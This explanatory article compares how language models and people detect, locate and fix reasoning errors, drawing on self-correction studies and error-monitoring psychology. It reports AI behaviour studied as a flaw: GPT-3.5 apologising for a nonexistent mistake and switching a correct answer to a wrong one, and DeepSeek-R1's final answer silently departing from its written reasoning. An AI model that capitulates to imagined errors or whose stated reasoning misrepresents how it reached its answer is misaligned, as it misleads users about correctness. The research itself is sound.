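# Detecting a reasoning mistake versus recovering from it in language models

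## What it means to detect, locate and recover from a mistake

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually writes out the steps of a multi-step problem before it answers, and any step can be wrong. Whether it still reaches the right answer then depends on its ability to notice that something is wrong and its ability to correct it. Psychologists separate these two abilities in people, as Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. Language models show one without the other often enough that researchers measure them separately, and the difference matters to anyone who asks a model to check its own work.

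Take a word problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? She uses seven eggs, nine remain, and the answer is $18. Now suppose that a model, partway through, writes 3 + 4 = 6. From there it can end in four ways:

- Noticed and fixed: the model writes that 3 + 4 is 7, works out that nine eggs remain, and answers $18.
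- Noticed and not fixed: it writes that the egg count looks wrong, goes over it again, and still answers $20.
- Unnoticed but right in the end: the reasoning runs on to $20 without a word about the slip, and the answer beneath it is $18.
- Unnoticed and wrong: reasoning and answer both come to $20.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the faulty opening for this problem. They placed it at the start of the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and let that model continue. Its reasoning carried the mistaken count of six eggs through to $20, but its final answer redid the sum with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave $18. The text never mentions the mistake, but Phan and colleagues suspect that the model registered it internally.

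It is not always clear whether a model has noticed a mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions containing a planted mistake and asked them to finish. GPT-4o mini accepted the line 42 + 14 = 54 and halved 54 to get 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given a line that made $40 less $7 equal $89, called it a typo, replaced $89 with $33 and reached the correct total. Mistral Large began by proposing to review the solution for mistakes, recalculated the $33 and also got the total right, but it never pointed out the wrong figure, so its response falls somewhere between noticing the mistake and missing it.

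A model can also repeat a mistake when it reviews its answer. In an example from *CyberCorrect* (2026), a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price, and a model adds the two to get 35%. When asked only to reconsider, the model answered 35% again. It gave the right answer, 32%, after a prompt explained that the second discount applies to the reduced price. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, found that of the wrong answers that stayed wrong after the model reviewed them, 56.1% were unchanged.

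### Terms

The slip occurs in the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of thought, often with checks and changes of direction. DeepSeek-R1 is one such model. It puts a special marker between its reasoning and its answer, so a reader can see when the two disagree.

*Detection* means noticing an error in a piece of reasoning or an answer. *Localisation* means identifying the first wrong step. In the egg problem, that step is 3 + 4 = 6. The later line 16 − 6 = 10 subtracts correctly but uses the wrong total from that step. *Correction* means replacing a faulty step or answer with a right one.

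Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested each of these on the models' own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 45. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 and corrected 43. These are old, small models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a detection score cannot be used as a measure of correction. Haiku could correct more than it recognised because Li ran the tests as separate requests, so a model that re-solves a problem may reach the right answer without judging the old one wrong.

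Locating a mistake is a separate task from detecting it. When Li added the model's own guess at the faulty step, corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Haiku, though a stronger DeepSeek model went from five to eight out of 30. A wrong guess can lead the model to change the wrong step. Accurate locations help modestly. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and about 20% when the prompt marked the faulty passages.

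*Recovery* means ending with the right result after a fault, whether or not the model noticed or mentioned it. The term is deliberately broad because a correct final answer shows little about how the model reached it. Tyen (2024) notes in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that a chain of thought can contain a mistake and still lead to the right answer, or contain none and lead to a wrong one. Telling kinds of recovery apart therefore requires reading the text. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did this by hand after failing to build an accurate automatic annotator. They called a recovery "faithful" if the model explicitly identified the error and "unfaithful" if it produced the right answer without doing so. They also checked that each planted error would have changed the answer if the model had carried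 it through, since otherwise the model would have had nothing to recover from.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a stricter standard for "noticed and fixed", counting a case only if the model starts down a wrong path, recognises the error, abandons the path and reaches the correct answer. It also separates corrections that follow clear evidence, such as a result of x = 6 where the problem requires x > 7, from those that begin with only a suspicion.

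A *false alarm* occurs when a model treats sound reasoning as faulty. Phan and colleagues give an example from the model Qwen3-4B. Tom spends $48 on a headphone set and a $4 CD, and the task is to find how many more CDs he could have bought without the headphones. The solution subtracts $4 from $48, divides the remaining $44 by $4 and correctly gets 11. Qwen3-4B rejected this solution on the grounds that Tom should have the full $48 to spend. A model that acts on a false alarm can make a correct answer wrong. In the *MatSciBench* tests, self-review worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was criticism of something correct.

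Those were tests of *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its own work with no outside information about whether it is right. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, require that the same model produce the first answer and the revision from the same information. A model is therefore not doing intrinsic self-correction if it runs its code and reads the error message, or if a person tells it that its answer is wrong.

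Some detectors give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Researchers grade them by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random faulty case above a random sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC measures only detection. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe, meaning a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer.

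### The arithmetic of self-review

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then reviews every answer. Let *p* be its accuracy before the review. The review flags a share *d* of the wrong answers and repairs a share *r* of those it flags. It also flags a share *f* of the right answers and spoils a share *b* of those. Answers without a flag stay as they are. Then

accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*.

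The first term represents the right answers that stay right after the review, and the second represents the wrong answers that the review repairs. With 1,000 questions and *p* = 0.80, the model starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones.

| Review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 0.82 |
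| The same, but *f* = 0.2 | 60 | 80 | 0.78 |
| Perfect detection (*d* = 1, *f* = 0), *r* = 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 0.84 |

Ten more false alarms per hundred right answers are enough to turn a gain in accuracy into a loss. If repair is weak, even perfect detection raises accuracy by only four points, because the model detects all 200 wrong answers but leaves 160 of them uncorrected.

Tao and colleagues came close to that last case by telling five models whether each of their first answers to four-choice mathematics questions was correct, which gave the models near-perfect detection. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers and fixed between 17% and 41% of the wrong ones. Ruling out the old answer and guessing among the other three would fix 33%. Mistral Large, at the low end of the range, went from 75.0% to 77.6% accuracy.

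Earlier versions of the formula use two rates instead of four. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write accuracy after review as a weighted sum of the share of right answers the model keeps (here 1 − *fb*) and the share of wrong answers it corrects (here *dr*). Two rates are easier to measure because they need only the answers before and after review. But a low *dr* can come from missing the fault or from failing to fix it, and only the four-rate version separates these two causes. Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between the two rates. Averaged over three benchmarks, prompting Llama 3 8B to look for errors raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 29% to 49% but lowered the share of right answers kept from 91% to 68%.

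Accuracy totals alone are even less informative. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reworks a well-known result of Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The totals would be the same whether the model made eight correct answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 wrong and fixed all nine that were wrong at first. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes another problem with scoring: if the scoring program can extract an answer from the second response but not the first, it may count a repair even though the model changed nothing of substance.

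Whether review helps depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy, *p*. Review raises accuracy only if *dr* is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *fb*. Reitich puts this threshold at 3 for an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 for an accuracy of 0.95. The review in the top row of the table, which raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82, would lower it from 0.95 to about 0.92. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case in which Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers on a set of yes/no reading questions and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Because 89% of its answers were right to begin with, it still spoiled more answers (159) than it repaired (122).

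The same reasoning gives a standard for the alarm itself. Let its precision be the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Acting on a flag then repairs an answer with probability precision × *r* and spoils one with probability (1 − precision) × *b*. The two are equal when

precision = *b*/(*b* + *r*).

Acting on the detector's flags raises accuracy when precision is above this break-even value and lowers it when precision is below. With *r* and *b* both at 0.5, the break-even precision is 0.5. In the top row of the table, 120 of 200 flags are justified, a precision of 0.60. With *f* = 0.2, it is 120 of 280, or 0.43. If repair succeeded only 20% of the time and *b* stayed at 0.5, the break-even precision would rise to 0.71, so a model that is worse at repair needs a more precise detector. Precision, unlike AUROC, also depends on how many of the answers are wrong, so a detector with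 an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms on a model that is nearly always right.

In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply a rule of the same form to drafts that answer questions about financial reports. They revise a draft only if the predicted share of missing or wrong facts exceeds damage/(recovery + damage). A generic instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% of the facts that drafts had missed and damaged 6.7% of those they had right. At these average rates, about 45% of a draft's facts would have to be missing or wrong before the generic check recovered more facts than it damaged.

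A precise detector can still lead to few corrections. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector that read a model's internal activity flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps, a precision of 0.89. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps, using the best-performing messages, corrected 11.8% of the errors and spoiled none of the correct steps.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives an upper bound on the accuracy that repeated rounds of review can reach, assuming the rates stay constant from round to round. In the notation used here, accuracy settles at *dr*/(*dr* + *fb*), which is about 0.86 for the top row of the table.

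### Three settings

Experiments place a model before a mistake in different ways, and a rate from one setting need not hold in another.

In some tests, the model is asked to judge a text. Phan and colleagues used two collections of such tests, ProcessBench and BIG-Bench Mistake. The model reads a question and a chain of thought with at most one wrong step, and it returns the number of that step, or −1 if it finds none. The request indicates that there may be a mistake, and the model does not have to continue the reasoning it judges. These tests measure localisation and false alarms, but not correction.

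Checking while generating is different because nobody asks the model to check. It has to interrupt its own reasoning when the wrong step is already in the text that every later step builds on. Natural mistakes of this kind are scarce and laborious to label, so experimenters often plant them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used a second model, instructed to act as an "evil mathematician", to write a single next step that was plausible but wrong, in the first person and in the style of the previous steps. Experimenters usually measure recovery in this setting, and the text after the mistake may or may not show that the model detected it.

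The accuracy formula applies directly to what Kamoi and colleagues call post-hoc correction, in which a model revises after completing its answer. The model sees its whole answer, and the request to look again can itself suggest that something is wrong. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models with the first answers held fixed. All five lowered average accuracy on the yes/no questions, though a neutral wording lowered it least. The more forcefully an instruction urged a switch, the more the harmful changes it added outnumbered the helpful ones. Tao and colleagues found that when models revised their ratings of film reviews, an instruction to revise only on finding a specific error sharply reduced the number of revisions and shrank the loss, but did not remove it. The values of *f* and *b* therefore depend on both the model and its prompt.

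## Human evidence since 1966: noticing an error and fixing it

Psychologists have timed people's errors and corrections since the 1960s, mostly with tasks so simple that almost every error is a slip, meaning that the person knows the right response but makes the wrong one. In a choice-reaction task, people press a particular key for each signal in a series. When they have to answer fast, they sometimes press the wrong key, and many then press the right one without being told of the error.

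Rabbitt (1966) timed these slips in one task with four possible responses and two tasks with ten. Errors and the responses that corrected them both came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than equivalent correct responses. A person who had to look at the signal again and choose afresh could hardly be faster than usual, so the speed of the corrections suggests that people were using information they already had. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, report that external cues did not affect the speed of correction in Rabbitt's ten-choice work, and that people corrected every error. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, say only that people could correct most of them. They also describe a later experiment in which corrections followed errors by 179 milliseconds on average, while ordinary correct responses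 took 382 milliseconds.

Reporting an error is a different task from correcting it. Rabbitt also asked people to press a separate key whenever they noticed an error. According to Yeung (2004), they signalled most of their errors but rarely all, and the signals could be slow and unreliable. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reports that corrections can follow an error within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and that people make them even when told not to. Signalling is voluntary, and it declines more than correction does with age and when people have a second task to do. *How Does Error Correction Differ from Error Signaling?* (Ullsperger and von Cramon, 2006) compared the two directly and likewise found that people corrected errors faster than they signalled them.

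People can also correct an error without noticing it. In an antisaccade task, a light flashes on one side and the person has to look to the other. Sometimes the eyes jump towards the light first and then turn back. In one experiment that Yeung and Summerfield discuss, people corrected all of these errors but noticed only half of them.

People correct some errors before they press the wrong key. Electrodes over the thumb muscles sometimes pick up a small contraction in the wrong thumb just before the correct thumb presses its key. According to Vidal and colleagues, people consciously detect about a third of these "partial errors". They also divide the number of partial errors by the total number of partial and full errors to measure the share of wrong starts that people stop in time. Children aged 8 or 12 made almost three times as many full errors as 20-year-olds (9.7% against 3.5%), yet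 both groups stopped about three quarters of their wrong starts. In healthy adults, pressure to go faster cut this share from 93% to 71%. An error rate alone therefore cannot show whether people are making more wrong starts or stopping fewer of them.

### How a correction can come before awareness

It seems odd that anyone could fix an error without noticing it. Yeung and Summerfield explain how this could happen with the drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical account of quick decisions. Let *v* be the balance of evidence, positive when it favours the right key and negative when it favours the wrong one. With each new sample of evidence,

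*v*(*t* + 1) = *v*(*t*) + *δ* + *cW*,

where *δ* is the average push of the evidence, *W* is random noise with a mean of zero, and *c* sets the size of the noise. The person presses the right key when *v* reaches a bound *θ* and the wrong key when it reaches −*θ*.

Suppose that *θ* is 10 and *δ* is 1. A run of bad noise carries *v* down to −10, and the person presses the wrong key. But the system is still processing evidence from the signal, which pushes *v* back up by one unit per sample on average. About 20 samples later, *v* reaches +10, the level that triggers the right key. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that decides before all the votes are in. The late votes show, without a recount, that the decision was wrong.

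The model also explains when people fail to catch their errors. They do worse when the signal is brief or the next signal follows too soon, because both cut short the late evidence. Detection also depends on the cause of the error. Later evidence usually contradicts a wrong answer given too hastily (a low *θ*), but if the error occurred because the signal was hard to make out (a low *δ*), the later evidence is just as poor. Yeung and Summerfield note that people in difficult perceptual tasks are often unsure of an answer but rarely certain that it was wrong.

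If late evidence can correct an error without the person's awareness, awareness may depend on the correction. Steinhauser, Maier and Hübner (2008) built two explanations of error signalling into the same neural-network model and compared their predictions with people's behaviour. The better fit came from the explanation that people detect an error by detecting their own internal correction of it. If so, people would correct a slip before noticing it, the reverse of the usual order. They would also have trouble noticing errors for which they cannot produce the right response. Yeung and Summerfield agree that processing continues after the response, but they argue that some further step must come between correction and awareness, since people remain unaware of some errors that they correct.

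### Two brain responses to an error

Electrodes on the scalp record two characteristic voltage changes after an error. The *error-related negativity* (ERN) is a negative wave over the front and centre of the head that peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the wrong response. Its main source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The *error positivity* (Pe) is a positive wave further back on the head that appears a few hundred milliseconds after the response.

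In the antisaccade experiment, the ERN was equally large whether or not people noticed the error, while the Pe appeared reliably only when they did. The ERN also varies with how fast and how often people correct their errors, but the Pe does not vary with the strength of the correcting activity when experimenters hold detection rates equal. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that the ERN reflects the processes that lead to rapid correction and that the Pe reflects awareness.

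There is strong evidence that noticed errors produce a larger Pe than unnoticed ones, but the evidence for a larger ERN is mixed. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) had 63 people judge whether numbers were above or below 55, and press a third key for two special numbers and for immediate repeats. After every response, people said whether they thought it was right. They noticed 57.8% of their errors. In the 32 people who also wore electrodes, noticed errors produced a larger Pe and a somewhat larger ERN, but the ERN difference fell just short of statistical significance until the analysis allowed for variation in the timing of the stimuli. A classifier trained on the whole scalp recording distinguished noticed from unnoticed errors with 64% accuracy (chance was 50%), and it did best about 260 milliseconds after the error, when the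 Pe occurs.

The disagreement may arise partly because people miss errors for different reasons. If a stimulus is blurred or the rules are complicated, a person may have no clear idea of the right response. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) point out in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* that this weakens both the ERN and the person's ability to report the error. The two would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

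### Single and double dissociation

Psychologists say that two abilities *dissociate* when one can fail while the other works. In a *single dissociation*, an injury or condition impairs ability A and spares ability B. In a *double dissociation*, a different injury or condition also impairs B and spares A. A double dissociation is much better evidence that the two abilities rely on separate processes, because a single dissociation can arise when one task is harder than the other.

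The antisaccade result is a single dissociation, because people corrected errors that they did not notice. One process could still explain this result. Suppose that each error produces an internal signal, and that the eyes turn back when the signal reaches 3 but the person becomes aware of the error only when it reaches 6. The person would then correct every error with a signal between 3 and 6 but be unable to report the correction. To rule this out, a study would also have to find the opposite case, in which people notice their errors but cannot fix them even when they have the chance.

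Cases where people notice an error but have no chance to fix it are easy to find. On 3 August 1985, a French traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line before a late train coming the other way had arrived. Vidal and colleagues report that the controller realised the error almost at once but had no means of contacting the driver. The trains collided and 35 people died. The controller knew what had gone wrong and how to put it right, so the case shows that noticing an error is not enough without a means of acting on it, but not that the brain handles noticing and fixing separately.

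Studies of patients with brain damage come closer to a real test. Maier and colleagues compared seven men who had damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring areas with seven healthy men and seven men who had damage outside the frontal lobes. Each man pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, ignoring the arrows above and below it, and then judged his own response "correct" or "wrong".

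| Measure | Cingulate damage | Healthy | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra negative voltage after errors, compared with correct responses (microvolts) | 1.8 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Telling own errors from correct responses (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) | 97.7 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Errors corrected without any instruction to do so | 20.4% | 12.0% | 14.2% |
| Drop in error rate on the trial after an error (percentage points) | −1.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

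The early brain response barely distinguished the patients' errors from their correct responses, yet they reported their errors as well as the other groups did, and their Pe was normal. The damage did affect accuracy after an error, which improved in the other groups but not in the patients. This is a single dissociation between early monitoring and awareness. It does not separate noticing an error from fixing it, since the patients could do both. With only seven people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in either ability.

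Swick and Turken (2002), in *Dissociation between Conflict Detection and Error Monitoring in the Human Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, reported a different result from a single patient with an injury to the upper part of the region. The patient had a small ERN and corrected fewer errors than healthy people did, but still showed the brain response to conflicting stimuli. This too is a single dissociation, between registering a conflict in the stimulus and handling an error in the response.

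Damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, tends to impair both the noticing and the fixing of errors. In *The Role of Intact Frontostriatal Circuits in Error Processing*, Ullsperger and von Cramon tested seven patients with such damage and nine with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In a review of this and related work, Maier and colleagues report that lateral prefrontal damage shrinks the ERN and often impairs correction, and that another study also found impaired awareness of errors. They suggest that the region supports the internal correction on which both the ERN and awareness may depend. So none of these patient studies provides a double dissociation between noticing and fixing, and the lateral prefrontal cases suggest that the two share at least one process.

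In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) found a double dissociation between two ways of noticing an error, rather than between noticing and fixing one. Skilled typists copied words while a program secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. Their typing slowed after real errors, even when the screen showed the right word, but not after inserted ones. Their reports, however, mostly matched the screen. According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, the vast majority took credit for the program's corrections and accepted the inserted errors as their own. About 20% had noticed nothing unusual, even when asked directly. Logan and Crump conclude that one process monitors the fingers and another monitors the text.

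### Detecting an error or cancelling it

Many researchers treat the ERN as a sign that the brain has detected an error. Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto-Cancellation of Action Slips*, argue that part of the ERN reflects an attempt to cancel the wrong keypress while the finger is still on the key. In their fast letter-sorting task, 30 people held the wrong key for 120 milliseconds on average and the right key for 142. Hold time was almost unrelated to how quickly people had pressed the key, so haste does not explain the shorter presses.

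Pfister and colleagues then divided each person's errors into short and long presses. The ERN was larger for short presses (−4.2 against −1.2 microvolts) and peaked earlier (52 against 75 milliseconds after the keypress). In a separate analysis, they split the brain activity into parts tied to pressing and releasing the key, and found an error response in each. They also simulated an established theory in which the ERN arises because the right and wrong responses are active at the same time. The simulation reproduced the error response to the keypress but not the one to the release.

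Muscle recordings fit this account. Vidal and colleagues describe experiments in which the contraction behind a wrong keypress started like any other but weakened about 30 milliseconds later, before the key had gone down.

If this is right, the ERN doesn't measure detection alone, because it also includes the start of a remedy. Pfister and colleagues still include detection as a passive component alongside the active one. A simpler explanation of their data could be that strong detection causes both a large ERN and a quick release, although the separate activity at release is harder to explain that way. Lifting a finger cancels the wrong response, but to fix the error the person still has to make the right one.

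### Mistakes of reasoning

In all these tasks, correcting an error is easy once the person notices it, because there are only a few keys and the person knows the rule. But someone who has chosen the wrong method for a statistics problem can know that the result is wrong without knowing which method is right. This is much closer to a language model's situation partway through a chain of thought.

Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, had people think aloud as they solved statistics problems. Sometimes they spotted a particular error immediately, and sometimes they ran a routine check though nothing seemed wrong. At other times they only suspected an error, often because a result looked odd, and had to search for the cause, so detection came before localisation. Participants were better at catching slips in carrying out a calculation than errors in the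 choice of method, which fits the idea that people notice an error most easily when they can already produce the right alternative.

In writing research, Hacker and colleagues (1994) also treated detecting an error and correcting it as separate outcomes in *Text Revision*, which had students work on texts that contained errors. A reader can tell that a paragraph is confusing long before working out why, and may find it easier to write a new one than to repair the old one.

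The most detailed evidence comes from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people say 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, gave students this kind of problem and a version without the words "more than", for which the easy subtraction was correct. Only about a fifth solved the tricky version, while nearly everyone solved the easy one. Students who got the tricky version wrong were about ten percentage points less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy one, which suggests they sensed a problem but didn't correct it.

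In *Conflict Monitoring in Dual Process Theories of Thinking*, De Neys and Glumicic (2008) found a similar gap between what people said and what they did. Their problems described a person drawn from a very lopsided group. For example, the group might contain 995 nurses and five doctors, and the description might suggest a doctor. People thinking aloud rarely mentioned the group sizes. But when the group sizes and the description suggested different answers, people took longer and went back to the sizes more often, even if they then answered "doctor".

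Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) propose three stages of reasoning in *What Makes Us Think?* First, a problem brings one or more intuitive answers to mind. Second, the person may or may not detect a conflict between them. Third, if the person detects a conflict, they think more carefully, but this doesn't guarantee a better answer, because they can either set the first answer aside and look for a better one (decoupling) or look for reasons to keep it (rationalisation). The experiments supported a distinction between detecting the conflict and overcoming the intuition, and also showed that people sometimes fail to detect the conflict at all.

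This drop in confidence is the closest the human evidence comes to showing that people notice an error but don't fix it when they have the chance. But a drop in confidence is a very modest kind of noticing. It does not show that people know their answer is wrong, let alone where they went wrong, and the wording of the bat-and-ball problem could make some people uneasy for other reasons. The drop is also an average, so it can come from a minority who strongly sense an error while the rest sense nothing.

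### What carries over to language models

The human results give good reason to measure noticing, reporting and fixing errors separately in language models. They also make silent recovery, like DeepSeek-R1's in the egg problem, less puzzling, because people also correct errors they cannot report. A model that notices an error may still not fix it, just as a person may use the extra time to defend the wrong answer.

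The distinction between slips and harder mistakes may be the most useful part of the human research to apply to language models. A model that writes 3 + 4 = 6 can usually work out the right answer on another try and compare the two, but a model that lacks the method for a problem has no right answer to compare with. If models are like people in this respect, they should notice and repair careless arithmetic far more often than errors of method, and a test built only from planted arithmetic slips would overstate their ability to do both. The distinction may also help explain why models left most of their wrong answers unfixed when Tao and colleagues told them the answers were wrong, although that study did not separate slips from other errors.

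The human evidence cannot show how a model detects or corrects its mistakes. The ERN comes from a brain controlling a moving body, and a model has no half-finished keypress to cancel. When a person makes a slip, evidence about the signal is still arriving and can overturn the response. A model normally has the whole question from the start, so no new evidence arrives to overturn a wrong step.

Human experiments also measure separate abilities through separate channels. A keypress records the correction, a spoken word records the report, and electrodes record what happens before either. In a language model, the report and the correction appear in the same stream of text, and the model learned to produce that text partly from people's descriptions of their own errors. The words "wait, that is wrong" may therefore result from a check the model made, or may only be a phrase that often appears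 at such points. Experimenters can test this more directly in a model than in a patient, by running the same model many times from the same point, with and without the mistake, and comparing the results.

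## 2022 to 2024: asking models to review their own answers

Early work on self-review assumed that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. If so, developers could improve a model's answers without retraining it, by asking it to review them. Kamoi and colleagues trace the assumption to a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues on models that write critiques to help human evaluators, an idea that later became part of research on oversight. In the same year, Bai and colleagues had a model revise its own harmful responses.

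### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 turned this idea into procedures that many others copied. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, write feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. The model repeated the last two steps, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in view, until the feedback called for no more changes or the model had done four rounds. The prompts included examples of feedback that pointed to a particular phrase or line and proposed a change. Given a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the model wrote that the loop was slow, suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, and rewrote the program to use it.

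Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), the loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones about three quarters of the time. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

Grade-school maths was the exception. GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not improve. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the models' failure to detect their mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its maths was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated that the model's answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

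Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from maths and programming in which the loop had failed. In 33% of them the feedback gave the wrong location for the error, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 6% the model applied good feedback incorrectly. They conclude that feedback was the main problem. Feedback here includes both locating the error and proposing a fix, and a model can do the first without being able to do the second.

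*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. An "actor" attempts the task and an "evaluator" scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the actor starts again with up to three of these reflections in its prompt. In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. It wrote in its reflection that it should have found the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded.

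With this method, agents completed 130 of 134 household tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The results raised hopes because the method needed no extra training and, as Shinn and colleagues argued, would improve as models did.

However, most of the error detection in Reflexion came from outside the model's own judgement. In the best runs on household tasks, a simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the known correct answer, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. For programming, the model wrote and ran its own tests, and the results gave it information it could not have got by rereading its code.

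Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the programming loop to see what each contributed. They used 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 60% |
| Written reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not detect when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and sometimes broke working code. With tests but no reflection, the tests revealed errors, but the model did no better than on its first attempt. Each step of eight points is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern is consistent with detection and correction both mattering. Poor tests also lowered accuracy. On another benchmark, MBPP, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, and 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared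 with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Developers still use Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a reflection only when an evaluator gives it a score of zero, so the agent still needs a separate signal of failure before it reflects.

### How known answers produced the gains

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) showed how much the earlier results on reasoning had depended on such signals. Reflexion's question-answering tests and a similar method called RCI used the correct answer to decide when to stop the review. The review ended as soon as the model was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

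Huang and colleagues ran the review both ways with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with five options each.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Review stops once the answer is right | One round, no outside information | Two rounds, no outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
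| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Even the large gain on CommonSenseQA is weak evidence of reasoning. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but random guessing could have raised it to 87.9%. Someone who knew only that an answer was wrong could fix half of the wrong answers by picking at random from the other four options, then from the remaining three if the first pick was also wrong.

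In some transcripts, GPT-3.5 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after reviewing it. One question asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with this answer, it apologised for a mistake it had not made, multiplied the daily cost by 15 instead of 30, and settled on $37.50. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often related to the question, so it is easy to find an argument for switching to one. GPT-3.5 first answered that a thrust with a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound, then reasoned that fencers use blunted swords and changed its answer to "competition".

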